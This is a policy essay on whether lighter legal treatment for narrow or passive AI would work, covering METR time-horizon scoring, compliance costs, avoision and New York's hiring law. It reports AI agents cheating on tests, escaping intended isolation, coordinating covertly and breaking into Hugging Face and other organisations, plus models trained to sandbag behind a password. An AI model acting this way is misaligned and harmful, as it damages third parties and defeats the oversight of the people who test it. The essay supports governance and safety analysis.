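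The most reliable test of narrowness would require narrow training data from the start and also test the model's capabilities. AlphaFold would pass, but the firm's prescription checker might not if it had been built on a general language model to save money. A test that counted refusals as evidence of narrowness would admit the checker, but also any general chatbot told to discuss only prescriptions. The EU's exemption for narrow procedural tasks avoids this choice because it depends on the task, not the underlying model.

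### A threshold based on task length

The length of the tasks a system can finish alone might seem a better basis for a legal line than words like "agentic", because it can be measured in hours. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures it by giving models tasks that take skilled people a known time. It then fits a curve to the success rate at each length to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

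In June 2026 METR published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure robust.

When a model is near the limit of a test, small changes in scoring can push its halfway point, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, beyond the test's range. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test take people between 8 and 16 hours, and a model completes four honestly and three by cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 40% of these tasks, and its halfway point is shorter than they are. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, and the halfway point is longer than any task in the test, so the researchers have to extend the curve to lengths for which they have no data.

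If a law gave lighter duties to systems with a horizon below 40 hours, Sol would qualify under one scoring rule and exceed the limit almost sevenfold under the other. By comparison, the dispute over DJI's Mini 5 Pro concerned about 1% of its weight. Counting cheating as failure would also reward cheating, since a model that cheated more often would have a shorter horizon and a better chance of lighter duties.

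Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, suggest measuring systems on several dimensions and adjusting the thresholds as evidence accumulates, much as lenders change the credit score they require when the economy changes. This would let a regulator correct a badly set threshold. They also warn that rules which change too quickly create uncertainty. That would be a serious weakness in a category meant to encourage safer designs.

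### OpenAI's line in September 2026

OpenAI set its own boundary in September 2026, when it paused training, evaluation and use of its most capable models "with tool-use (defined broadly)". On 20 September, an agent in a training run had got past a filter on internet address look-ups and sent a query to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

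The line combined the model's capability with the scaffold's tools. OpenAI didn't have to decide whether a model was an agent or how long it could work alone. It could apply the line quickly because it knew which of its models were the most capable and which runs gave them tools. An outside regulator would need access to the same information.

The phrase "defined broadly" also avoids a weakness in finer distinctions. Under Safin and Balta's levels, a tool that only reads outside sources gives a system less agency than one that changes records. But a request to an outside website also sends information out, so an agent with read-only permission can still send a message. A cautious regulator would therefore count every outside connection as a tool. That is tolerable for a temporary pause, but a permanent legal category this broad would group a chatbot that checks the weather with an agent that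 makes payments. A developer who had already added the weather tool would then have no regulatory reason to leave out payments.

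## Are narrow and passive systems safer, and would developers choose them?

OpenAI's pause in September followed several incidents in which AI agents got into computer systems without permission. These incidents are the best evidence for the premise behind a favoured category, that a system is safer if it does only one job or leaves any action to people. The largest was a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers.

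### The Hugging Face attack

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software. To pass a task, an agent has to exploit a given weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. Over the next five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

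OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and was running with fewer safeguards than its public products. The agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

The agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass a test that many of them couldn't pass. No person had told them to attack it. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Most agents had already worked out their flags by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. METR concludes they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program made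 no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI was slow to notice the agents. Staff had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

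METR's investigation has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing removed was important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

Other incidents followed the same pattern. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent doing research broke into a national health database in Australia, an incident that became public in September. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) describes an agent that altered a third party's database. Most of these agents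 were in training or under test, when companies often switch safeguards off, so the incidents may overstate the risk from products that customers use. They may also understate it, because AI companies look for such behaviour and an ordinary business might never notice it.

### What a passive system would have prevented

If the model behind the attack had been a chatbot without tools, it could have described the attack, but a person would have had to carry it out. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, told ITPro that an agent is unlikely to commit a crime in the background while its user is chatting with it. In his view, the risk rises dramatically when someone gives it a long, difficult task and walks away. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that the agents that drove the incident used an enormous amount of reasoning and rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible.

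The attack is much weaker evidence for favouring agents with a narrow job or limited permissions. Each of these agents had one task, and its main connection to anything outside its own virtual computer was an internal service for installing software. An inspector who classified the agents by their tools and permissions would have recorded them as isolated, with no internet access. OpenAI intended that isolation, but the agents could reach beyond it. A lighter category for isolated agents would therefore need evidence that the isolation works, from someone who had tried hard to break it.

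The attack also shows that agents can be more dangerous when they work together. METR found that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A regulator who assessed one agent at a time would have missed this.

### The dangers of narrow systems

Narrowness limits how many ways a system can do harm, but not how severe the harm can be. Aguirre compares an uncontrolled AI to a pet tiger and a tool to a chainsaw, which can kill but doesn't seek out victims.

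The expert virology model that he would regulate more strictly is a tool of this kind, and drug discovery is a similar case. Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that AI built to find medicines could also be used to design toxic substances.

In both cases the danger comes from the subject the model knows, which a test for narrowness or passivity doesn't assess. Aguirre makes his virology exception only in his licensing tiers. Under his liability scheme, the developer of a virology model could claim a safe harbour just by proving that the model does nothing except virology. A favoured category for narrow AI would need a list of excluded subjects, much as the FDA's exemption for clinical software excludes programs that analyse medical images.

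### Harm through advice

A passive system affects the world through the people who follow its advice. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the idea of tool AI in the early 2010s, used Google Maps as his example. It scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. But many drivers follow it blindly, as the pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. When thousands of them take the same short cut, the app changes the traffic without controlling any cars, and people in Los Angeles regularly accuse navigation apps of making traffic worse.

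Experts over-rely on advice too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, that the radiologists were free to overrule. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

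An AI system can also change people's minds deliberately. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A system can do this through conversation alone, without tools, so it could count as passive under most of the proposed definitions.

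Passivity therefore protects well against the kind of harm that happened in July but poorly against manipulation. Having a person carry out each action limits the number of actions and gives somebody a chance to object, but it doesn't help if the system has misled that person.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Karnofsky described a tool as software that calculates the best action and displays it, and an agent as software that calculates the best action and takes it. The calculation is the same, so a developer can turn a tool into an agent by changing the last step. Gwern argues that developers will keep doing this.

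One reason developers might not choose narrow and passive systems is money. Customers would rather have a task done for them than get advice on how to do it, and a person who has to approve every step slows the system down. Suppose an AI system takes an hour to do a task and a person takes ten minutes to check the result. Removing the person saves ten minutes out of seventy. If a better model does the task in one minute, removing the person saves ten minutes out of eleven. The person also adds less as the system improves. Around 2000, human players in "advanced chess" won games by choosing well among the moves their computers suggested. By about 2007, a growing share of games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

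Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better. A system that can act can look for the examples that would teach it the most, while a tool gets only the data that people give it. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it as good as a professional Go player. It became better than any human only after playing against itself.

Gwern adds that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. He admits this assumes the agent learns when to stop acting. The July agents hadn't learned that, though they had good reason to stop because the attack gained them nothing.

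The argument about learning is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns how developers train a system, not what the finished product does. AlphaGo learned by acting, but only on a Go board, and the result was a narrow system that Aguirre lists among the least problematic kinds of AI. A company could likewise train a model by trial and error and then sell it as a chatbot, though the training might still leave the model more inclined to act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the risks of superintelligence, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as companies train them to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. Aguirre agrees in part, writing that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to raise the other two.

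The argument about money is harder to answer. Gwern first published his essay in 2016, and the industry has since moved as he predicted, from chatbots to agents that write code and use a browser. The July attack didn't reverse this. OpenAI responded with stronger isolation, tighter control of its models and more computing power for monitoring, and in September it released a more capable agent. But Gwern also writes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, although the pressure to adopt them will remain. A favoured category would work against that pressure by making it more expensive to remove the person.

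### Drexler's bounded services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, offered a different view of the economics in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects AI to develop as a collection of services, each of which does a limited task with limited time and resources and delivers a result. To design a computer chip, for example, one service could propose layouts, another could test them and a third could estimate the cost, while engineers made the decisions. Together these services could do very advanced work without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

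The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier objected that an economy contains too many kinds of work for anyone to build special software for each, and that some of the work would change before the software was ready. Drexler answers that AI services can themselves develop new services. If they do it quickly and cheaply, a general agent loses much of its advantage.

He claims only that people can get the benefits without dangerous agents, not that such agents are impossible. A forum comment, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". His view is more useful to a regulator than Gwern's, because a favoured category has to offer customers an alternative they would accept.

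But most companies use one general model for many jobs, because training a separate system for each costs more than writing a new prompt. Aguirre, citing Drexler, thinks limits on computing power would change this by making modular systems the practical choice. Without such limits, developers have little reason to do the extra engineering.

The July attack also raises the question of whether instructions alone can keep a service within bounds. OpenAI had given each agent a separate task and limited access, roughly as Drexler recommends, but the agents pooled their work and adopted goals from one another. Services trained only on chip layouts would be far less likely to do this, so Drexler's case is much stronger for narrow models than for many copies of a general one.

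### What LawZero has shown

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to keep generality and remove agency instead. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build a system called Scientist AI. *Introducing LawZero* describes a system that would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. It would have no memory from one question to the next, so it couldn't follow a plan across them. It would also treat what people write as evidence, not as truth. If a website claims that a pill is safe, the system would learn only that the website makes the claim, and would then have to work out whether the claim is true.

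In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio notes that the agents in that year's incidents took actions that would be crimes if a human took them. Today's chatbots learn by imitating people and then by earning rewards, and he thinks these methods also teach them to deceive. He compares a passive system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

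Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm. Software would reject the action if the estimate was too high. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, and the guardrail rejects 95% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It would stop 19 harmful actions, miss one and block about 100 harmless ones. A customer might accept that many mistaken rejections for payments but not for editing a document.

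This use complicates the argument for a favoured category. A guardrail is useful only if people run agents, and a good one would make agents cheaper to use and easier to defend in a safety case. Lighter rules for such non-agentic systems might therefore increase the number of agents, which could still be a good result but isn't the one Aguirre wants.

By late 2026, LawZero had a formal safety case and substantial funding for its Scientist AI, but no finished system. The safety case, published in the middle of the year, concludes that a more accurate Scientist AI would also be safer, because the honesty that makes it useful also makes deception extremely unlikely. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and test core components. In September, Canada and Germany gave the organisation C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero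 receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described LawZero as building the system.

The safety case is a proof about a design. It doesn't establish that a trained system would match the design or be as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Even if LawZero builds a system that does both, it will have answered only part of Gwern's argument, because its claim that safety doesn't reduce accuracy is about predictions. A customer who wants invoices paid would still prefer an agent that pays them to a system that only makes accurate predictions about them.

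### What compliance costs

Whether lighter duties could outweigh such preferences depends on what the heavier ones cost. People who discuss the EU AI Act often quote two figures, €400,000 for a high-risk system and 17% of what the system costs to develop. Both go back to a study that the think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021). Its main estimates were:

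| Duty | Estimated cost | When a firm pays |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements for data, documents, human oversight and accuracy | About €29,000 for a system that costs €170,000 | For each high-risk system |
| Setting up a quality management system | €193,000 to €330,000 | Once |
| Maintaining the quality management system | About €71,000 | Every year |

The 17% comes from the first row. The €400,000 is close to the cost of the most expensive set-up plus one year's maintenance. The figure became well known through *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies. Mueller wrote that a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. He put the cost to Europe's economy at €31 billion over five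 years.

The CEPS researchers replied that he had misread their study. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be about a tenth of the total, and only to firms that weren't already doing any of the required work. Many firms already have a quality management system, and a firm that has to set one up can use it for all its products. For a firm with five high-risk systems, the €400,000 comes to €80,000 each.

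The researchers were defending their own work, but they interpret their figures correctly. Mueller's figure is still a reasonable upper estimate for a small firm with one high-risk product and no quality system. Many start-ups fit this description, and the rule could well determine what they build.

Neither figure measures what companies have paid. Both sides were discussing the 2021 draft, and no firm has yet had to meet the final Act's duties for the uses in Annex III. The 17% is also a poor guide to larger systems. Documenting a €10 million system may cost more than documenting a €170,000 one, but there is no reason to expect it to cost 59 times as much.

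For a large developer, these sums are tiny. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code, its coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. At that rate, it earns €400,000 in less than two hours. A developer that gave up the agent could still sell a chatbot that suggests code, so it would lose only part of this revenue. But if the passive version earned even 10% less, the company would lose $250 million a year, about 500 times the disputed figure. By the switching condition, relief from duties of this size would not change the product.

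Relief from the AI Act's duties wouldn't reward developers for building passive systems, because those duties depend on what people use a system for. A recruitment chatbot that ranks candidates is high-risk even if it has no tools, and a coding agent usually isn't high-risk. For the AI proposals, the relevant cost difference is between an agent and a passive system under rules like Aguirre's, and nobody has a good estimate of it. Strict liability for a serious incident could cost a developer far more than paperwork. Even without such a rule, OpenAI delayed large training runs and paid for a long investigation after the July attack.

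### Chinese firms and humanlike chatbots

In at least one recent case, large AI companies changed their products because of a regulatory category. In July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba said they would disable the humanlike custom agents on their services (*South China Morning Post*, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, 2026). China's rules for AI services that interact like humans took effect on 15 July. The draft that the Chinese internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It would have required providers to warn users against excessive use and to step in when users showed signs of addiction.

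The timing makes it likely that the rules caused the change. Both companies are large enough to afford compliance, so regulatory categories can probably influence large firms as well as small ones. The rules added duties to humanlike products rather than making other products cheaper to build, but either approach would push developers toward the other products.

It is less clear that the companies would give up a more important feature. These custom agents were an addition to general assistants, so removing them left the main products unchanged. Autonomy, by contrast, is why many customers pay for a coding agent. Users who wanted a humanlike companion could also move to a smaller app, and no one has yet reported how many did.

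The word "agent" is misleading here as well, because a chatbot with a personality mostly talks. The rules are about people becoming attached to it. Many of the products that ByteDance and Alibaba disabled would probably have qualified for lighter treatment under a category for passive AI.

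## How would favoured categories be gamed, and what would limit it?

ByteDance and Alibaba responded to China's rules by removing a feature. A firm can instead keep the feature and change only how the law classifies its product. This is avoision, which means following the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It lies between avoidance, which is lawful and may be what the regulator wanted, and evasion, which is illegal.

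The switching condition left out the option of a fake redesign. The hospital-software firm from the earlier example keeps $700,000 of the $2.5 million that the lighter route saves if it switches to a product that only checks prescriptions. If its lawyers instead find a $200,000 change that earns the lighter route but leaves the general assistant as it was, the firm gains $2.3 million. A bigger reward wouldn't help, because it would add the same amount to both options. The regulator has to make the fake redesign more expensive than the real one.

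### Avoision under the EU AI Act

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, work out how firms might do this under the EU AI Act. They include only conduct that complies with the Act's text, runs against its aims and saves the firm money. They sort it into three tiers, according to what the firm is trying to escape:

- Scope: the firm arranges its business so that the Act doesn't apply at all. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers altered plants with radiation and chemicals instead, which the rules didn't cover.
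- Exemptions: the firm fits itself into a carve-out. International whaling rules exempted scientific research, and Japan killed about 330 whales a year under that exemption. The AI Act exempts systems that developers build solely for research, and many that they release under open-source licences. A company could move commercial work into its research department, or publish a model under an open licence without the documentation that others need to use it.
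- Categories: the firm accepts that the Act applies but aims for a class with lighter duties. Chrysler designed its 2001 PT Cruiser to count as a light truck instead of a passenger car. An AI company could distil a large model into a small one that stays below 10²⁵ training operations, the point above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk.

A firm could try to escape the Act's scope with a human veneer, a person added to an automated process so that it no longer seems automatic. Suppose a lender's model scores 300 loan applications a day, and a clerk approves or refuses each one but follows the score 298 times. The lender could claim that its model only gives advice. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm might even claim that such a system falls outside the Act, which defines AI systems partly by their autonomy. That claim looks weak now, because the European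 Commission requires very little autonomy, which a system can have even if a person makes the final decision. A favoured category for passive AI would be easier to game, since a person's involvement would itself be the test. According to Yew and colleagues, Workday, which sells recruitment software, has already proposed a similar test, under which AI rules would cover a system only if it is a "controlling" factor in a decision.

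Another strategy is to present AI as ordinary software. Yew and colleagues call this reverse AI-washing, because AI-washing means selling ordinary software as AI. For example, a vendor's model could score every CV overnight and save the scores in a table. A simple program then lists the applicants who scored above 70. The vendor sells this program as a filter that follows rules written by people, which the Act's definition of AI excludes, even though every score comes from the model. The Commission's rule about joint outputs would probably defeat this strategy if the authorities found out about the overnight model.

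These strategies are hypotheses. Yew and colleagues write that little avoision under the Act has been documented so far, and they rely mostly on precedents from other fields. Courts hadn't interpreted the Act when the paper was written, so some of the strategies may fail. Firms in those other fields have gamed similar rules, but how often is unknown because nobody has counted the firms that simply complied. Yew and colleagues also accept that a loophole can sometimes lead to useful innovation.

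### New York's hiring law

Some observed evidence comes from New York City, where *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law doesn't require an employer to do anything about a bad ratio.

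Employers also have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule a person's conclusion. An employer that gives the tool's score 49% of the weight and the recruiter's impression 51% can conclude that it has no duties under the law. Nobody outside the company can see the weights or whether recruiters follow them. The law therefore accidentally creates a favoured category of tools whose output counts for less than a person's judgement.

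For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check what 391 employers had published. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and transparency notices from 13.

These numbers don't prove that the other employers evaded the law. Many may not use such a tool, and others may use one in a way that the rules don't cover. Eighteen audits would mean 60% compliance with the audit duty if 30 of the 391 employers had covered tools, but 6% if 300 did. The students could see only the 18 audits, so they couldn't tell these situations apart. Some documents may also have been hard to find. *New Research*, from Consumer Reports, a consumer group that took part in the study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use what the law makes companies disclose.

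In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city had looked at 32 companies and found one compliance problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective". According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had trouble identifying non-compliance when employers didn't disclose that they used AI. An employer that published nothing was therefore less likely to be caught than one that published a flawed audit.

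The 17 problems were only potential ones, and a company that forgets to post a notice isn't practising avoision. The review is good evidence that the city couldn't police the boundary, but weaker evidence that employers exploited it on purpose. DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, so a later count should be more informative.

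### Five routes and what would block them

The conduct that Yew and colleagues expect, together with the record for cars, drones and credit, suggests five routes into a favoured category that don't make the product safer:

| Route | How an AI firm might use it | Precedent | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Sells an agent as an "assistant" | Japan's whaling for "research" | Judge the product by its effect and likely modification |
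| Designing to the edge | Trains a model to just below a compute limit | DJI's Mini 5 Pro, a drone that usually weighs slightly more than DJI declares | Smooth schedules |
| Behaving well only under test | Trains a model to hide an ability from testers | Volkswagen's emissions software | Surprise field tests |
| Splitting | Sells a ranking tool as several clerical tools | Businesses that divide themselves into small legal entities | Joint assessment |
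| Drifting after approval | Lets an approved adviser gradually become the decider | Credit-scoring tools that reviewers stopped questioning | Expiry with review |

Judging by effect means classifying a product by what it does to people and what customers will predictably turn it into, whatever its maker calls it. Under this test, Tesla's description of Full Self-Driving as driver assistance would not have decided its category. The test would also close a gap that Yew and colleagues describe. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on its provider's duties. Further training may count as a substantial modification, while changing the system's behaviour through its instructions may not, even if the result is the same.

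If regulators can refuse the lighter route case by case, the legal uncertainty can remove a firm's incentive to choose the safer design. Suppose the hospital-software firm thinks there is a 30% chance that the regulator will refuse the lighter route for its new prescription checker. The expected saving falls from $2.5 million to $1.75 million, which is less than the $1.8 million the firm gives up by redesigning, so it keeps the general assistant. Large companies can spread this risk over many products, but a small firm may have only one. Regulators can reduce the uncertainty by giving binding answers in advance, but they need staff who can answer quickly, and each published answer shows other firms where the category's boundary is.

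Requirements that increase gradually, instead of jumping at a threshold, would remove the reward for staying just below it. For example, the law could require an agent's operator to hold insurance in proportion to the amount the agent can spend without approval. Lowering the limit from $5,001 to $4,999 would then save the operator almost nothing, while lowering it to $1,000 would save a lot.

A smooth schedule requires an exact measurement of every product, whereas a threshold only requires proof that a product is below it. Compute is hard to measure exactly, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. They ask whether a developer should count compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute lost when a training run failed and had to restart. A developer far below a threshold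 can ignore these questions, but under a smooth schedule it would have to answer them. The schedule could exempt the smallest developers, but that would create a new notch. A smooth schedule would also give every firm a small reason to under-report, while a threshold gives a large reason to the few firms near it.

Cheating on tests is a bigger problem for AI than it was for cars, because a developer can train a model to behave differently when it is tested. Yew and colleagues cite research in which van der Weij and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4 and Claude to perform at a chosen level on a benchmark when the prompt contained a password. A developer could use the same method to make a dangerous model look weak enough for lighter rules. Surprise field tests would instead examine how customers' copies behave in ordinary use, much as road tests do for cars.

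Such tests need large samples. If an agent does something forbidden in one session out of 1,000, an inspector has to read about 3,000 randomly chosen sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it. These sessions would include patients' records and companies' accounts, so customers may object. Small vendors would also have to store logs they might otherwise delete.

Inspections also have to be frequent. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, conclude from research on crime that certainty of punishment deters much more than severity. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) gives the fines under New York's law as $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that ignored the law for a year could owe about $550,000. But if the city catches only one violator in 17 among the companies it reviews, as the state's review suggests, the expected fine for a violator it reviews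 is about $32,000. Most companies can expect to pay less, because they may not be reviewed at all.

A category can also discourage firms from running their own tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties triggered the regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for them. The regulator would have to run the important tests itself or pay someone else to.

Joint assessment is necessary because parts that pass on their own can fail together. Suppose an employer uses one tool to shortlist applicants and another to choose whom on the shortlist to interview. Women have an impact ratio of 0.85 with each tool, so both pass the 0.8 test. But the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which fails. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision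 process or part of it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a system of dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel is less dangerous than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train. A regulator could treat such a system as a single model, as courts can do with companies that are split up to avoid a legal threshold. The main US law against job discrimination applies only to employers with at least 15 staff, so a business of 40 could divide itself into four companies of ten to avoid it. Courts can use the "integrated enterprise" test to treat those companies as one employer.

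Joint assessment gets expensive as the number of parts grows. Ten tools can form 45 pairs, and the vendor of one tool can't know which others a customer will connect to it. Each company may then blame another. Yew and colleagues expect providers to describe a product's purpose very narrowly, so that responsibility passes to any customer who does more with it. If the regulator holds the vendor responsible instead, a small firm that sells a harmless calendar program may have to answer for agents it has never seen, or refuse to let agents use the program.

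A product can drift out of its category without anyone planning to deceive. Engin and Hand describe credit-scoring tools that began as "decision support" but ended up determining the decisions as human reviewers increasingly deferred to them. A one-time check would miss this shift, which can happen even if the software stays the same. If approval expired after two years, the provider would have to show that the product still belonged in its category.

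The review of a medical tool could track how often clinicians override it, a measure that Engin and Hand propose. If doctors rejected 12% of its suggestions in the first year and 1% in the third, they may have stopped thinking about them. But the tool may also have improved, so the reviewer should check a sample of the accepted suggestions for errors.

When a product's favoured status expires, its developer has to pay to renew it, which is hardest on small firms. A €50,000 renewal would take a quarter of the annual revenue of a product that earns €200,000, but only 0.1% for one that earns €50 million. Expiry also weakens the incentive to redesign, because developers can't be sure that the lighter treatment will last. A legislature could limit this problem by guaranteeing the category's criteria for ten years and having reviews check only whether each product still meets them.

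The hospital-software firm gains $700,000 by switching to the narrow product, so it won't switch if logs, joint tests and renewals together cost it more than that. The regulator can therefore impose only limited costs, and should choose safeguards that block the easiest way to game the category with the product in question. A narrow model trained only on prescriptions can't easily become something else, so the regulator could largely rely on checking its training data. A general chatbot that qualifies only because nobody has connected tools to it would need nearly every safeguard.

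### Would another instrument steer better?

Developers can't easily avoid liability for outcomes by relabelling a product, because the victim's loss is the same whatever the product is called. A developer that expects to pay for harm chooses the safer design without anyone having to define "narrow" or "passive". Liability works well when an agent empties a company's bank account, because the victim knows about the loss, can show what caused it and has a good reason to sue.

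Liability works less well when the harm is small and widely spread. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants and costs each of them $100. The total harm is $1 million, but no applicant would hire a lawyer over $100, and most would never learn of the mistake. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that relying on liability can systematically undercompensate such people. They also consider prevention more valuable for irreversible harm. A category that requires tests before release can protect people in both cases, if the regulator can enforce it.

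Liability also steers only whoever ends up paying, and it may be unclear who that is. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a person who follows false medical advice from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company that deployed it could have added warnings, the platform could have labelled the advice, and the user could have checked it. A category at least makes clear in advance who has to do what. A scheme like Aguirre's, which combines liability with safe harbours, brings back the gaming problem, because a company that qualifies by relabelling its product also escapes strict liability.

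Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large developers instead of particular models or uses. For example, the rules could apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that only five to ten US companies are at the frontier. A covered company's duties would extend to everything it does, including how it protects its secrets and uses models internally. They don't settle on specific duties, which could range from publishing information to inspections like those at nuclear plants.

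Basing duties on a company's spending removes the reward for many of the tricks above. A company gains nothing by splitting a system into small models or calling an update a minor change, because its duties don't depend on the boundaries between its models. It could split its spending among several companies, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be easy to spot, given the small number of firms involved and the extensive legal experience with related companies.

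For the same reason, rules on large developers do little to steer design. A company that has the same duties whether it sells an agent or a chatbot has no regulatory reason to choose the chatbot. The sample definition is a partial exception, because it counts only spending on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of a typical human. A company that spent $2 billion a year on single-purpose systems, such as protein models and weather forecasts, wouldn't be covered, so the proposal contains a favoured category for companies that build only narrow AI. A company that builds both general and narrow AI would have a reason to record spending on general models as narrow.

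Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may miss dangerous systems from smaller firms if powerful abilities spread, and that they have no very good answer to this. Their approach works better than a category for risks that come from how a leading company trains and guards its models, but a category works better for products that hundreds of firms could build in a safer or more dangerous way.

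Sliding scales could replace categories entirely. Engin and Hand would score authority, autonomy and accountability, combining several measurements into each score, as national economic statistics do. Scales steer better than categories when the thing measured is closely tied to the harm and every developer can reduce it a little, as with an agent's spending limit.

A constructed score is easier to game than a direct measurement. Engin and Hand suggest the proportion of decisions a system makes without human approval as one component of an autonomy score. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions a day and asks for approval of 10, so it makes 90% alone. Its developer could add 100 trivial requests, such as whether to open the inbox. The proportion would fall to 45% (90 of 200), although the agent would still make the same 90 decisions alone. The user would also be more likely to approve requests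 without reading them. Engin and Hand accept that good measures will take extensive research.

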